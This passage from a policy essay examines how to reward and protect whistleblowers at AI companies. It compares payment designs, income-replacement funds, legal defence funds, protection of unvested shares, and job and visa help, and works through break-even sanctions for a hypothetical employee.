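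Very large rewards can also change how companies treat their staff. In a model by Iwasaki (2025), the probability of internal reporting rises at first as outside rewards grow, but then falls to zero. Presumably a moderate reward gives companies a reason to listen, but a huge one gives employees a strong reason to report outside without telling the company. Texas McCombs' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model in which managers stop telling employees about defects when rewards are excessive. If Hannah's company had worried about a $79 million award, it might have shown the raw results to one person instead of four.

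Hiring could suffer too. In *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire*, De Mot and Mungan (2024) analyse employers who turn down productive candidates because they seem likely to report wrongdoing. AI companies might avoid people who had published criticism or worked for a safety organisation, who are often the people best able to recognise a danger. All of this is theory, and the field evidence on internal reporting is more reassuring. But nobody has tested awards close to the size Hannah would need.

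### An office for AI whistleblowers

Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for a government office that would receive tips about AI companies, investigate them and reward the people who sent them. The two about money are that whistleblowers should receive a large share of the sanction and that sanctions should exceed what a company expects to gain by breaking the law. Because AI careers are lucrative, Beri and Baker suggest a share above the usual 10–30% unless the sanctions are large enough to provide the extra incentive.

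Raising Hannah's share from 20% to 40% would halve the break-even sanction to $196 million, but that is still a large sum, and the government would give up another fifth of every sanction it collects. Beri and Baker would also consider excluding some people, such as auditors, who already have good reasons to report what they find.

Their other recommendations aim to make retaliation less likely and tips more likely to succeed. The office should forbid retaliation, ideally without waiting for a complaint, and offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence. At least four of their 30 whistleblowers received death threats. The office should accept anonymous tips, protect its computers against hackers, and have enough money and staff to read the tips properly. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in 2024, and critics say its team of 30–50 people is far too small. The office should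 also publicise the programme, including through compulsory training; earn trust through endorsements from officials and industry leaders; and advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation.

Good staffing and advice may be better value than a bigger award. Doubling the chance that a sound tip leads to an award has the same effect on the break-even sanction as doubling the whistleblower's share, and the government doesn't have to give up any of the sanction. Advice could also stop someone like Elena from risking her job for an award that no programme would pay.

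Beri and Baker want governments to introduce such a programme gradually, because companies might use a very generous one as an argument against audits. Their evidence for rewards comes mostly from other people's research. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers they studied used a process that could have paid them. They know of just one other paper devoted to designing whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), and describe it as more theoretical than their own.

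*Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out a system for approving frontier models before release, puts less weight on rewards. It recommends both rewards and stronger protection for developers' staff, but its main proposal is that companies should not enforce non-disparagement agreements about risk, or punish criticism by interfering with vested benefits.

### Help that does not depend on a large fine

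*Financial Rewards for Whistleblowers in the Fight Against Economic Crime* (2025) explains that reward programmes aim mainly to help detect and deter crime. A government, charity or company that wanted to compensate whistleblowers for lost careers could do so more directly.

| Design | Who would pay | What would trigger it | How people could abuse it | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment | Government | Criminal charges, or an official finding that a warning was sound | Sending trivial or invented warnings | For some frauds, but not for AI safety |
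| Income replacement | Developers, through a levy, or government | Losing a job after a protected report | Reporting something just before an expected dismissal | No scheme for AI whistleblowers; unemployment benefit covers part of a wage |
| Legal defence fund | Donors or government | Needing a lawyer because of a report | Backing cases that embarrass a donor's rivals | Yes, on a small scale |
| Protection of shares | The employer | Dismissal after a protected report | Reporting something in order to keep shares vesting | Only in part |
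| Help with finding work | Non-profits, government or other developers | Leaving a job because of a report | Giving jobs to friends, or hiring people for a rival's secrets | Informally |

Viviani (2026) reports in *New $25 million whistleblower program promises big payouts sooner, DOJ says* that the Justice Department promises big payouts from its programme of fixed payments. The maximum, however, is $30,000, which is less than three weeks' pay for the median engineer at Anthropic. That would be more useful for paying a lawyer than as compensation. According to A&O Shearman, the programme will initially run for only three years, so someone who reports near the end can't be sure what will follow. Legal 500 expects the department to add other subjects, which could in principle include AI, but reports would still have to concern a crime.

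If Hannah had a 50% chance of receiving a fixed payment and waited only one year for it, the payment would have to be about $13 million to cover her loss, assuming the same lawyer's share and tax rate as before. The $25 million that the Treasury has set aside would not quite cover two such payments.

But a fixed payment could reward Elena, whose employer has broken no rule. An authority could test whether a model can get round the filter, and pay her if it can. The authority would need technical experts, which Ganz and Koch recommend for any agency that receives reports about AI. It would also have to pay only for serious problems that the company had failed to fix, or employees might send it every ordinary bug. The hardest cases would be warnings about future models, because the authority might have nothing to test yet.

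Income replacement would reduce the loss itself. If a fund covered three-quarters of Hannah's loss, her expected loss would fall from $2.4 million to $600,000, even if the SEC never opened a case. The study of unemployment benefits suggests that more people would report wrongdoing if they had this protection.

Paying the median Anthropic engineer 80% of her income for two years would cost about $900,000. Twenty such claims a year would cost $18 million, less than 0.1% of the revenue of one developer that earns $20 billion. A levy on all large developers could easily cover this, but the fund should recover the money from any company that a court finds guilty of retaliation, so that companies that treat their staff well don't pay for those that retaliate.

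To limit abuse, the fund could require whistleblowers to have a reasonable belief in the danger, and refuse anyone who made their first report after receiving notice of dismissal. It could also end payments when the person finds similar work, and ask for repayment if they are later awarded back pay. These rules wouldn't stop all abuse, and a fund that investigated each claim as slowly as OSHA does would pay too late to help with immediate expenses such as next month's rent.

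Fines for retaliation are another possible source of money. Ganz and Koch want these fines to go to the person harmed, as in California, rather than to the state, and they would link the amount to the company's revenue. California's current maximum of $10,000 would replace about one week of the median engineer's pay.

A legal defence fund helps people earlier. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that Koch founded, offers defence grants to AI whistleblowers and puts them in touch with lawyers, some of whom work for free. Its Third Opinion service lets employees put questions to independent experts anonymously, without disclosing confidential information. This could keep an employee from making a mistaken report, which would help them more than winning a lawsuit afterwards.

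If a charity paid Hannah's legal costs and she didn't have to share her award with a lawyer, the break-even sanction would fall from $393 million to $255 million. But long cases would soon exhaust a small fund. The legal fees in Trevor Murray's case against UBS were almost $1.77 million, so a $5 million fund would cover fewer than three such cases. A rule that the employer pays the employee's costs if she wins, but she never pays the employer's, lets a fund recover and reuse some of its money. Donors should also have no say over which companies the fund takes on, especially if they own shares in a competitor.

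Protecting Hannah's unvested shares would help her more than any of these, because they account for $3 million of her $4 million loss. If she could keep them, the break-even sanction would fall to $98 million, or to $33 million if protection also cut the added chance of retaliation to 0.2. A fixed payment of about $1.1 million could then cover the rest of her loss, on the same assumptions about timing and success as before. The company would be giving her only what it had already offered, although she would receive the shares without working for them.

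A law could require a company to place a dismissed whistleblower's unvested shares with an independent trustee, where they would keep vesting until a judge decided the case. If she lost, the shares would go back to the company, which would discourage people from reporting merely to keep their shares. The arrangement would also remove much of the company's reason to delay the case. It would not protect her if the report itself caused the share price to fall.

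Existing protection is much patchier, although Ganz and Koch think courts would probably compensate a whistleblower for lost shares. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) reports that OpenAI removed non-disparagement terms from its future employment contracts in 2024 and that Anthropic removed them from its standard agreements. The guarantee in *Certified Safe* would go further by preventing a company from taking away vested benefits, but it would not protect unvested shares, which are most of what Hannah would lose.

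Money cannot fully replace a job someone wanted, so a whistleblower may also need help to find a new one. Such help now depends on goodwill and contacts. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who left OpenAI and signed the 2024 open letter, now work at Anthropic, according to AIWI. A third signatory, Jacob Hilton, runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. A government could make help more dependable by reserving some posts at its AI institutes for people who have lost their jobs after a protected report. It would have to advertise the posts and assess candidates on merit to avoid giving them out as favours.

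A public salary would cover only part of the loss. Someone who moved from a job paying $557,000 a year to a public post paying $200,000 would still lose $357,000 a year before tax. But she would keep up her skills and have a recent reference, which might make her next application to a developer easier.

Even a generous fund would not be enough for people on work visas if they had to leave the country before they could use it. Ganz and Koch propose letting whistleblowers stay temporarily if their reports appear well founded. Beri and Baker suggest offering people who report from abroad S visas, which the United States gives to some informants. Either measure would cost very little compared with an award, and might matter more to a foreign researcher than another million dollars.
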